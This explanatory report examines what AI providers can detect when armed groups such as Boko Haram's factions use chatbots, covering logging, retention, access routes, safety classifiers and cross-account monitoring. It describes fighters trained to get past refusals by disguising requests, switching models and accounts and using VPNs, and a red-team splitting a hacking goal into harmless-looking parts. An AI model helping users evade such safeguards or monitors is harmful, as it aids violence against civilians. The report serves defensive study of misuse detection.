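# What AI providers can detect about misuse by armed groups in conflict zones

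## What does an AI provider record when someone uses its model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in reply. The best-known models, including OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run in data centres, and people reach them over the internet. A provider is a company that runs a model on its own or rented servers and gives others access to it. A developer is the organisation that trained the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are both, but a different company can also run a developer's model, in which case that company holds the records of its use.

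An armed group is an organised non-state force taking part in an armed conflict. Its members have phones and can use the same apps as anyone else. An AI provider has no observers in conflict zones such as north-east Nigeria or Yemen, so most of what it can learn about these users comes from the records its systems make while answering them.

Suppose someone in Maiduguri, the largest city in north-east Nigeria, uses a chatbot app to ask how much weight a small commercial drone can carry. A courier firm, an aid agency or a fighter in an insurgent group might want to know that.

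### From the phone to the model and back

The record usually begins at registration, before the user asks the model anything. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects an account holder's name, contact details, login credentials, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. Users enter most of this themselves and could make it up. Payment information is harder to fake because a card can normally be traced to a bank that has checked the customer's identity, but users on a free plan don't pay.

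Some users never register. OpenAI sets cookies (small files stored in the browser) that preserve the preferences of people who are not logged in, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) refers signed-out users to the company's general privacy policy. In signed-out sessions, the provider does not have even a false name for the user.

Anthropic collects identity documents only in exceptional cases. ConductAtlas, a website that compares old and new policy texts, shows that Anthropic added "Verification Data" to its privacy policy with effect from 8 July 2026. The category covers an image of a government identity document, a photo or video of the user, and facial geometry templates. Anthropic may ask for these "in certain circumstances", and The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes a requirement for some users, not all.

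A question sent from a phone travels through a mobile operator to the provider. It arrives with an IP address, the number to which the provider's servers return the answer. OpenAI logs that address with the date and time, and uses it to estimate the user's general area. Google also estimates location from the IP address, and can use information from the device or a home or work address saved in the user's Google account. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also listed the name of the mobile operator or internet service provider and the time zone setting.

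Two common arrangements limit what an AI provider can learn from a user's IP address. With carrier-grade NAT, a mobile or internet operator puts many customers behind one public address. A VPN passes traffic through another server, so the provider sees that server's address instead of the user's. Using either one does not show that a user has something to hide.

Providers also collect data about the user's device. OpenAI records its name, operating system, identifiers and browser. Identifiers are useful to an investigator because they can stay the same when the user changes network or opens a second account. Google's mobile app can collect call and message logs, contacts, the list of installed apps and the content of the screen, depending on the permissions the user grants. If the user connects their phone's address book to OpenAI, the company uploads details from it and checks which contacts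 also use its services. If all the members of an armed group had accounts and at least one of them turned this feature on, OpenAI would have a partial map of who knows whom.

Providers also collect the conversation itself, including the prompt, the reply and any documents, images, audio or video the user attaches. Anthropic's earlier policy expressly included the metadata inside uploaded files, which for a photograph can include when and where it was taken. Google collects the intermediate steps its model takes to reach an answer as well.

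Models can now search the web, run code, and read or send messages in accounts that the user has connected, and each of these can add to what the provider records. Under the July 2026 policy text that ConductAtlas reproduces, whatever Claude retrieves from a connected service becomes part of the user's "Inputs", just like a typed prompt. How much the provider stores depends on where the tool runs. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic's documentation for software developers, when Claude runs code in Anthropic's containers, the data stays there for up to 30 days. When Claude instead operates the customer's own computer, the screenshots and files stay in the customer's environment, and Anthropic handles only what the customer's software sends to the model.

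### How long the record lasts

Investigators can use a record only while the provider keeps it, and retention periods vary widely. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, but users can choose 3 or 36 months instead, or turn off automatic deletion. If the user turns off the "Keep activity" setting or opens a temporary chat, Google keeps the conversation for 72 hours. It keeps chats that human reviewers have seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes their own copy. OpenAI keeps ordinary conversations until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days. It may keep data from banned accounts for longer. Anthropic keeps consumers' data for five years if they allow it to train on their chats, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

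Retention periods are shorter for business customers. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a limit of 30 days for prompts and replies sent through its programming interface, with exceptions for enforcing its rules and complying with the law. Its developer documentation, somewhat inconsistently, describes conversation content as not retained by default. Some organisations obtain zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep prompts and replies after answering. Anthropic excludes its consumer plans from this arrangement, and an organisation has to apply for it through the sales team.

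Even under a "zero data retention" agreement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are models that score prompts or replies for signs of prohibited use. If the classifiers flag a session, the company may keep the text itself for up to two years.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has also withheld the arrangement from its most capable models unless it expressly authorises an exception. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' retention for these models on every platform that offers them. It explains that some misuse, such as espionage and data-extortion campaigns, becomes visible only across many requests. This is a fairly direct admission that checking messages one at a time is not enough, and it applies quite strongly to a question about drones.

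### Five routes to a model

The provider sees most when people use its phone app. A customer's software can also send prompts and receive replies directly through the provider's API (application programming interface). In that case, the account belongs to whoever pays for access, often a company. Customers may also buy access through a cloud company. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company handles the data under its own retention rules, and any retained text stays in its environment. So even a developer that never publishes its model may not hold the conversations people have with it.

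On the third route, the user opens a product that another company has built on the API, such as a study aid or a translation app. That company registers the user and forwards the question under its own account. The request normally reaches the provider from the company's server, so the provider doesn't receive the phone's address or identifiers. Anthropic requires this setup for customers with zero data retention, and its API rejects their requests if they come straight from a browser. Companies can send Anthropic profiles of their end customers, but those profiles contain only what the company puts in them.

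A reseller relay can look much the same to the provider. Such a relay sells access to a model through accounts it controls, often without the provider's permission.

The last two routes use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Many people use such models through a host, a company that runs someone else's open-weight model and sells access to it. Others run the model on their own machine, so their questions stay there.

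| Route | Who holds the account data | Who holds the text | Who holds neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | The provider | The provider | None of the companies that supply the answer |
| Provider's API | The provider, or the cloud company that sells the access; the data describe the paying customer | The customer; also the provider or cloud company, for a limited time | The developer, in most cases, when a cloud company runs the service |
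| Third-party product built on the API | The product's maker; the provider knows the maker only | The maker, if it keeps logs; the provider, for a limited time | The provider, as regards the end user, if the maker has zero data retention and nothing is flagged |
| Open-weight model run by a host | The host | The host, if it keeps logs | The developer, unless it is also the host |
| Open-weight model on the user's own machine | Nobody | The user | The developer and every provider and host |

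Account-level detection means finding misuse from the information tied to an account: registration, payment, network address, device, and conversation records. In the first row, one company holds all of this information. In the third row, the provider may have the text of the conversations without knowing who wrote it, and in the fifth row, the provider has no role.

### What someone asked, who asked it, and what it was for

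A good deal of confusion about what providers "know" comes from treating these three questions as one. The first is the simplest. If the provider has kept the text, it can see that someone asked how much weight a drone can carry.

The person using an account may not be the account holder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal case in which attackers stole a company's API key, the password-like code that identifies a paying customer, and used it for roughly three weeks. During that time, the account data pointed to the company. If someone in Maiduguri borrows a phone and uses the owner's account, the records also point to the wrong person. Even a correct name may not help a provider much, because the provider would still have to connect it with an armed group.

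The record has no field for the third question, the user's purpose. Someone has to infer it, which is difficult when a request is dual-use, meaning that its answer could serve lawful or harmful purposes. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems can pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance", so trained staff assess flagged conversations alongside the surrounding messages and the account's behaviour over time. The drone question would look different after a week of questions about parcel prices than after a week of questions about army checkpoints. But staff see only what the systems flag, and the drone question on its own contains nothing that would obviously trigger a classifier.

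Knowing who a user is, what they asked or why they asked it does not tell a provider the other two. When someone uses a model through a third-party product, the provider may have the text of their request but no way to identify them. Under zero data retention, the provider knows which organisation pays for the service but does not keep the text of unflagged conversations. Firmly identifying a user as a member of an armed group would still not establish their purpose, since people in armed groups also ask about school fees and malaria.

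### Which countries the providers serve

Providers publish lists of the countries from which they allow access. The table below compares the current lists for six countries at war or close to one. The first column uses OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, and the second uses OpenAI's separate list for its API. The third uses Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?*. The last uses Google's list for the Gemini API and AI Studio, Google's site for software developers, which does not cover the consumer app.

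| Country | ChatGPT | OpenAI API | Claude | Gemini API and AI Studio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yemen | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sudan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Myanmar | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No | No |
| Ukraine | Yes, "with certain exceptions" | Yes, "with certain exceptions" | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI does not name the Ukrainian exceptions on either list, but they are probably due to US sanctions on Crimea and the occupied parts of Donetsk and Luhansk. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI serves Afghanistan, Somalia, Libya and Mali. Both companies serve Burkina Faso, Niger, Chad and Iraq. Syria is on none of the four lists. Google directs developers in unlisted countries to Vertex AI, the version of the Gemini API offered by its cloud business.

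The lists affect what a provider can infer from a network address. A connection from Maiduguri is unremarkable to all three companies. A connection to Claude from Sanaa, the Yemeni capital, breaks Anthropic's rules whatever the user types, so a Yemeni student has as much reason to use a VPN as a Yemeni fighter does. If they use one, Anthropic sees a foreign address in both cases.

The lists also do not keep determined users out. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts used from unlisted places, but it can do so only if it detects that use. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from barred regions kept using its services, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. Russia is on none of the lists, yet between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign against Ukrainian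 government bodies and linked the campaign to the Russian state.

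## How do armed groups in conflict zones get access to AI models?

The most detailed evidence concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. The conflict around it has killed roughly 43,000 people and displaced about 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The movement has two rival factions, Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS) and Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the international network of Islamic State (also called ISIS or ISIL).

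In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published "God has helped us, and so will AI", a field study of how both factions used AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They named six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's developer also releases models for download, but *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes the group as using the company's own chatbot. If so, the fighters' questions went to the providers' servers and left records divided among six companies.

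### Trainers, laptops and subscriptions

Former ISWAP members told Juelich that foreign operatives repeatedly visited their camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to use AI. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across the faction's territory. In Al Jazeera's account, which appears in Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a former commander remembered a projector and a big screen. Chow reports that a former commander said he first saw OpenAI's logo at a training session. The trainers, whom the interviewees called "the white guys", were probably members of the wider Islamic State network.

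The trainers brought laptops with VPNs and encryption software already installed. They taught commanders how to phrase questions and how to get past a chatbot's refusals. Afterwards, users could go back to a trainer for help when a chatbot would not answer. Some of the teaching took place online, and ASIS International describes support that went on for several years. JAS members said they had also received training, through different jihadist contacts. Juelich thinks AI skills are spreading between armed groups through the same channels that have long spread knowledge of weapons, drones and tactics.

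Islamic State also supplied paid subscriptions. The factions ran accounts on several platforms with help from contacts outside Nigeria, according to HSToday. It would be useful to know whose names and bank cards were on the accounts, because payment details help an investigator only if the payer has a visible connection with the fighters. If a supporter in another country paid with an ordinary card, the provider had the real name and bank details of someone who might never have been near Lake Chad.

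OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all serve Nigeria under their current country lists, so an ISWAP fighter with a phone and an internet connection could open a free account without needing a foreign one. The subscriptions probably allowed heavier use and gave access to better models. The VPNs may also have hidden the fighters' traffic from the local mobile operator, which an insurgent in Nigeria has at least as much reason to worry about as an AI provider.

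### Questions go up, answers come down

Both factions set up special AI units behind the front line. ASIS International says the units had five to 20 people, while according to Al Jazeera, a former JAS commander described a unit of 23 working from a solar-powered room. The members included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers, who would have been better able than most fighters to judge whether an answer made sense. The units asked the chatbots questions, used the answers to advise the chain of command, and also trained commanders.

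Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools themselves. They passed questions up to a commander or a member of the unit, who typed them in and sent back the answers. Leaders limited access to trusted, trained operators to keep oversight, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026).

The Nigerian military had dug trenches to protect its positions. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a former ISWAP member says the fighters had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and used AI to learn how to do it. If the question took the usual path, an operator with a laptop typed it on behalf of the fighters at the trench, and other men rode the motorcycles. The provider would then have received a question about stunt riding from someone who had no plans to ride. Even if it had identified that person,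 it would have found a technician some distance from the attack.

One account may therefore serve many fighters. A former fighter told Juelich that the group had once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, and had learned with the help of AI that sending 20 was sometimes better. One person could have typed that question. The provider would see a single user, and the registration, device data and payment record would not show how many people acted on the reply. The number of banned accounts is therefore a poor measure of how many fighters they served.

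Some members typed their own questions. Bomb-makers often kept laptops beside them as they worked and went back to the chatbot each time they ran into a problem, according to the Dominican Republic Post text. One account might therefore have held a series of questions about the same device, which a provider should have a better chance of noticing than a lone question about motorcycles. Juelich made a similar distinction when speaking to the news agency AFP. She said the trench question was not necessarily sinister, but with explosives "that's where safeguards should kick in, and they haven't".

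Running everything through a few operators also makes an armed group easier to detect, because the operators' accounts would collect an unusual mixture of topics, such as captured weapons, vehicle repairs, battlefield tactics and reviews of failed attacks. If twenty fighters each asked one question on their own phones, an investigator would have much less to connect.

The factions' operators also tried another company's model when one refused a request, and they switched accounts when a provider blocked one or it became risky to use. Each provider would therefore have had a record of only part of the unit's work. A ban would have removed an account, but the unit would still have had its laptops and trained operators.

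In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), national security expert Rebecca Hersman says that AI companies may notice suspicious behaviour, intelligence agencies may hold classified reports, and researchers may hear things in interviews, but nobody has a secure way to combine this information. She has proposed a "fusion center" where cleared officials and company representatives would share what they have.

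### How good is the evidence?

Juelich (2026), the interviewer and so the best authority on the dates, writes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that she conducted the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026. Press accounts give different dates. Small Wars Journal puts the interviews in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, and France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) dates the most recent to mid-2025.

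The earlier dates are probably those of the events the former members described. Most of their accounts concern 2023 and 2024, though one man could speak about AI use in 2025. ADF Magazine describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024. Most of them were therefore recalling events from several months to about three years earlier.

People can remember some of this quite well after three years. A man who watched foreigners project a chatbot onto a screen is unlikely to misremember the projector, but he may be much less reliable about which of six chatbots gave a particular answer, or exactly what it replied. Many fighters would never have known, because they heard the answer from a commander or a member of the AI unit, who might have added his own expertise. "AI told us" could mean that a chatbot produced the advice, or that an experienced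 bomb-maker did so after consulting one.

This makes it important to know how many of the 27 had used a chatbot themselves, but the press coverage doesn't include that figure. The closest figure comes from Skai.gr's *ISIS και Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, according to which about ten of them talked about AI in connection with explosives. Because the factions restricted access so tightly, some of the interviewees were probably repeating what they had heard from others.

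Former members may also have reasons not to be fully truthful. Some might exaggerate how advanced the group was to make their own knowledge seem more valuable, and others might shift responsibility for a bomb from themselves to a machine. Juelich told France 24 that she had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and that getting people to open up took a lot of trust-building. She also held about two interviews per person on average, which would have given her chances to return to doubtful points. This strengthens the testimony but cannot replace the conversations with the AI models. Enikos' *«Ρώτα το Grok»* (2026) cautions that the testimony does not prove that every answer was accurate or that every attempt to use one succeeded. The providers' logs could settle much of this if the companies still have them and can identify the relevant user accounts.

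#### Did AI make the group more dangerous?

Uplift is how much more a user can do with a model than without it. Former members described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. According to HSToday, Juelich does not measure how much of this was due to AI, or claim that AI made possible attacks that could not otherwise have happened. This is hard to reconcile with a passage from her report, quoted by ASIS International, on coordinated drone attacks "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". The interviews better support the more cautious account, because the factions were also gaining combat experience and receiving outside help during those years, and the interviews cannot separate those influences from the chatbots' influence.

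The motorcycle episode is a reason not to judge uplift by fighters' enthusiasm for AI. One former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." But whatever the chatbot contributed, the training still involved plenty of trial and error. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died while practising the jump and eight managed it. The group later jumped trenches in an attack, so it may have considered the training worthwhile.

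Other researchers doubt that AI changes much for groups like this. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* argues that many terrorist groups are fragmented and short of resources, that few of their members are scientists or engineers, and that guns and simple bombs already work. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, accepts that chatbots can make some activities more efficient but finds limited evidence that they significantly improve operational capability. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that Juelich's interviews supported what his own research had begun to find.

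The CSIS argument about resources fairly describes many armed groups, but Islamic State provided ISWAP with teachers, laptops and subscriptions. ISWAP then had to find only a few capable people to use the tools. A group without such a patron might fit the CSIS description better.

#### Would it still work?

The models that the fighters used are now old, and Juelich did not test whether the fighters' methods of getting past refusals would work against current safeguards. They might not, but a fighter who got past those safeguards today would have a far more capable assistant. Juelich notes that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them. These results do not show that any armed group is doing the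 same, but they suggest that the problem did not disappear with the models of 2024.

### Supporters' forums and other conflicts

CREST's *Technology evolves the tactics* reports that on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a frequent user of a chat server run by Islamic State claimed to have consulted the free version. Anyone who could reach the website could use that version without a subscription or a trainer.

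Islamic State supporters have since become more systematic. Researchers at Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks terrorist use of the internet, infiltrated a technical forum where supporters taught one another how to use AI and get round its safety restrictions. Al Jazeera reported on the forum in September 2026. Newser's *ISIS affiliate pushes recruits to embrace AI* reports that an Islamic State affiliate has also published a ranking of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek, and steered readers towards privacy-focused tools for "sensitive queries".

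Unlike the interviews, this material shows what supporters recommend, and a supporter on a forum may live thousands of kilometres from any fighting. It suggests that techniques can spread without anyone travelling to a camp to present them. Supporters can also share paid subscriptions, because anyone with the password can use them. When several people share one, the provider sees a single customer whose questions vary in subject and perhaps in language, as it would with a family or a small office. The ISWAP subscriptions are the clearest case of sharing inside an armed group.

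Juelich also argues that similar training "has likely reached other affiliates", since Islamic State runs its provinces as an integrated network. The inference is reasonable, but there is little evidence to test it against. HSToday calls her study the first of its kind on an active terrorist organisation. If that is right, nobody had done comparable fieldwork on such groups in Sudan, Myanmar or Colombia by mid-2026. A DW article on extremist groups' growing use of AI offers a hint from the Sahel, citing researchers who study the drones of Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali. Drone analysts' beliefs about the group are weaker evidence than testimony from former members, and they do not establish how anyone there gets an account.

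The other groups may use chatbots without researchers knowing. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, judged in June 2025 that terrorist groups in Africa were only beginning to use AI and had shown little sophistication. Its example from ISWAP was using AI to edit videos and written messages. By then, if Juelich's interviewees are right, foreign trainers had been visiting ISWAP's camps for about two years. Researchers had been relying largely on what such groups post online, and an AI unit that answers a commander's questions has no reason to post anything.

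### Laptops, and perhaps phones

In the press accounts, interviewees who describe equipment mention laptops and projectors. There is much less evidence that fighters share phones to use a chatbot, even though a phone is the device they are most likely to have.

Phones may play a role. Former members said they used AI during operations to adjust their tactics, so people in the fighting must have sent questions to an operator with access, probably by phone or radio. In that case, the provider would have seen only the operator's laptop.

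Ordinary fighters may also have quietly used chatbots on their own or borrowed phones, whatever the rules were. According to HSToday, the rules "generally" kept them out, which leaves room for exceptions. Mid-level commanders and technical specialists would not necessarily have known what the young men under them did in the evening. Shared laptops and accounts have been reported in north-east Nigeria, but shared phones are so far only a plausible route to a model there.

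### What the companies replied

OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that its policies prohibit terrorist activity and that its systems are designed to refuse requests about building weapons or facilitating violence. OpenAI added that when it finds misuse, it can shut down the account, block others connected with it and cooperate with the police. Anthropic replied that "no single company can counter these threats alone" and mentioned its automated safeguards, its threat intelligence staff and its work with outside partners.

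ASIS International reports that AI companies also told *The New York Times* their safety measures had improved significantly since 2024, but it calls this claim debatable. It cites a review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, which found that the major companies' safety commitments had mostly eroded since 2025. It also cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused only 57 per cent of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases.

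OpenAI and Anthropic described their policies and capabilities in their replies to the *Examiner*, but according to the newspaper's report, neither addressed whether it had found any of the accounts that Juelich's interviewees described, which would be the most useful thing to know. If a provider banned ISWAP's accounts in 2024 because it had worked out who was behind them, its methods can sometimes identify users despite VPNs and foreign subscriptions. If it never noticed the accounts, its methods were little use against the group that outsiders know most about.

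OpenAI's ability to block related accounts is the most relevant of these measures because the factions moved between accounts. To use it, OpenAI has to find a link between the accounts, such as a shared device, payment card or network address. A unit that changed accounts but kept the same laptop might leave such a link. OpenAI would have fewer links to find if the unit's contacts abroad also supplied a new card and its VPN gave it a new address.

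Former members said AI models sometimes refused their requests on sensitive subjects, but they regarded these refusals as manageable. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* reports that they disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects. A refusal prevents one answer, but the operator can then rephrase the question or take it elsewhere. The refusal can still alert the provider to a problem with the account if a person or an automated system follows it up.

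## How do providers search for misuse among ordinary conversations?

A refusal comes from the model itself, which receives the prompt, the earlier messages and any standing instructions from the provider, then answers in full, answers in part or declines. Developers train the model to behave this way and publish some measurements of this behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released with the model in September, reports tests with plainly harmful prompts in 16 policy areas. Through the API, with no standing instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67 per cent of them, so roughly one prompt in 19 drew some help. In Anthropic's own app, where standing instructions include safety guidance, it responded harmlessly to 99.53 per cent. The instructions also led the model to refuse 0.34 per cent of acceptable questions on sensitive subjects, compared with none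 through the API.

Anthropic wrote the prompts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. These languages cover Yemen and much of the fighting in Ukraine, but the list omits Hausa and Kanuri, which many people in north-east Nigeria speak. Long conversations are also harder for the model than single questions. Anthropic's reviewers found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes agreed to something it had already refused.

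Refusal works best when the request itself is objectionable. The question from Maiduguri about how much a small drone can carry is dual-use, and a model that refused to answer it couldn't help a courier firm with the same question.

### Classifiers in real time

Providers run classifiers alongside the model to score conversations as they unfold. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are mostly Claude models prompted or trained to detect one kind of violation, and several can run on the same conversation at once. If the score is high, the provider can add instructions that steer the reply, or stop it. Repeated violations can lead to a warning or a ban.

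Running a large classifier on every message takes a lot of computing power, so providers first use classifiers that need less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a suspicion score from the numbers the main model computes while writing its reply. If that score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, to decide whether to block.

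The researchers ran this system on real Claude traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent, or 50 in every 100,000 exchanges. An earlier version had refused 0.38 per cent. Some flags may have been correct, but most were probably mistakes, because very few people ask a chatbot for help with a nerve agent.

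It is harder to say how much the system misses. Hired testers made about 198,000 attempts to break it over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, but no method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to beat, but the tests covered a narrow class of weapons that insurgents in Nigeria have not, as far as anyone knows, asked about. Anthropic has recently added classifiers for high-yield explosives and conventional weapons development, which are much closer to what Boko Haram's former members described, but it announced them without error rates.

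A provider can also choose how many false alarms to accept. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no such switch, so nearly one in 20 could have. With the switching in place, Fable 5 did much worse on science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level test, fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches by about 85 per cent in testing, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

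Broad blocking is tolerable for virology because few customers need help with it. But a provider that blocked every question about drones, vehicles, radios and fertiliser would lose many customers who ask for legitimate reasons, such as farmers.

Classifiers also can't detect misuse in conversations they don't screen. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these chats bypassed the company's biological-weapons classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026.

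### Why most flags would be wrong

Armed groups make up a tiny share of any large service's users, which limits what even an excellent classifier can do. If 1,000 of a service's 10 million users belong to armed groups, a classifier that flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else will flag 990 members and about 10,000 other people. These numbers are invented, but the two rates are not far from what Cunningham and colleagues measured for their probe. When set to flag 0.1 per cent of a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the probe missed about 1.4 per cent of recorded attacks.

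The classifier would correctly flag 990 members. It would also flag 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999,000 users, or 9,999 people. The share of flags that are right is therefore:

990 ÷ (990 + 9,999) ≈ 9%

About ten innocent people would be flagged for every member of an armed group. If the service had a billion users and still only 1,000 of them were members, about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

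A classifier can still be useful when only nine per cent of the users it flags are members. A user picked at random has a one in 10,000 chance of being a member, compared with about one in 11 for a flagged user. If a reviewer spent 20 minutes on each of the 10,989 flags, the work would take one person about two years, which a large company can afford. Banning every flagged user automatically would remove about ten non-members for each member.

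A second signal can make flags much more accurate. Suppose the provider also checks something unrelated to the text, such as how the account connects, and this check flags 90 per cent of members and 1 per cent of other people. If the two signals are independent, the second check will also flag 891 of the 990 members the classifier caught, but only about 100 of the 9,999 innocent users it flagged. About 90 per cent of the users flagged by both signals will then be members, but the provider will miss 99 members whom the classifier had caught.

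Independence here means that an innocent person who sets off the first signal is no more likely than any other innocent person to set off the second. This is seldom true. A journalist in Maiduguri who covers the insurgency types questions about bombings, connects from the same city as the fighters and may use a VPN for her own safety. She does all of this because of her work, so the second signal adds much less information than it would if the two were independent. If half of the wrongly flagged users also set off the second signal, about 5,000 of them remain and the share of correct flags falls to 15 per cent.

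| Invented example | Members flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| With a second, independent signal | 891 | About 100 | 90% |
| With a second signal that half of the wrongly flagged users also set off | 891 | About 5,000 | 15% |

Two classifiers that score the same text are an especially poor pair. When Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempted attacks, the two classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's did with those of the larger classifier. Combining the two classifiers brought only modest gains, while combining the probe with the larger classifier worked much better. But because the comparison used attacks, it mainly shows that the probe and the classifier miss different attacks, not how often both would wrongly flag the same journalist.

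The invented example also understates how many innocent users would be flagged, because it counts users, whereas real classifiers score messages or exchanges. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of messages and each user sent 100, nearly 10 per cent of innocent users would be flagged at least once, assuming the errors were random. In practice the errors would cluster somewhat, because a chemistry teacher might be flagged several times and most people never, but the share of innocent users flagged would still be far above 0.1 per cent.

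The example also assumes that members' messages reveal their membership. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of weapons requests can still miss a fighter who asks only about motorcycles. If the classifier in the example flagged 300 of the 1,000 members instead of 990, fewer than 3 per cent of its flags would be correct.

Laboratory tests can hide this. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which tests systems for spotting misuse, includes 582 harmful sequences of requests and 583 harmless ones. On such a set, 99.9 per cent of the flags from the classifier in the example would be correct, but only because half of the cases are harmful.

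### Going back over stored conversations

A classifier that examines only one conversation cannot detect some misuse. When the security firm Trajectory Labs tested Fable 5.1, the safeguards blocked requests that stated a harmful hacking goal. The testers then split the work into requests that were each defensive or educational. Anthropic reports that they produced a working attack in four sessions, each time with help from a second, less capable model. Boko Haram's operators also moved between companies' models, although there is no evidence that they divided tasks this carefully.

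Each harmful goal in the benchmark has three to 13 parts, with a median of seven. In a harder version, the designers insert requests from a matching harmless sequence into about half of the gaps between parts, so that a monitor cannot rely on the suspicious parts being next to each other. Real accounts look more like the harder version, since people who build weapons also make harmless requests.

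A provider has to keep a record of separate interactions to connect them. One method is hierarchical summarisation, which Anthropic uses to monitor for hacking and to monitor cases where Claude operates a computer. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse across the account. This lets a reviewer take in weeks of activity, but the summaries can omit important details, such as the name of a village mentioned in a conversation summarised as "asked about drone payloads".

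*Magnet* (2026) proposes keeping a running list of the components of a harmful capability that each user has obtained. Harmless sessions, however many, remove nothing from the list, and a component requested twice is counted once. This suits detecting a bomb-maker who returns to a chatbot over several months, but it could also eventually flag a patient hobbyist. The method tracks a single user ID, so it relies on the attacker not spreading the work across accounts. ISWAP's operators changed accounts when a provider blocked one, which would have restarted the list.

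*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) studies the case that *Magnet* leaves out, in which an attacker can open any number of accounts and give each one a small task that looks harmless alone. The defender looks for connections across a stream of requests from tens of thousands of users. The research concerns hacking, where the parts of an attack have to fit together technically. Questions about ambushes, fuel and motorcycle repairs are less closely related, so they would probably be harder to connect.

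Providers can sometimes detect misuse from the volume of messages. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run fake people on more than 20 dating apps, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign of the fraud. An armed group's AI unit of a dozen people in the bush sends far fewer messages, so volume is less likely to reveal its misuse.

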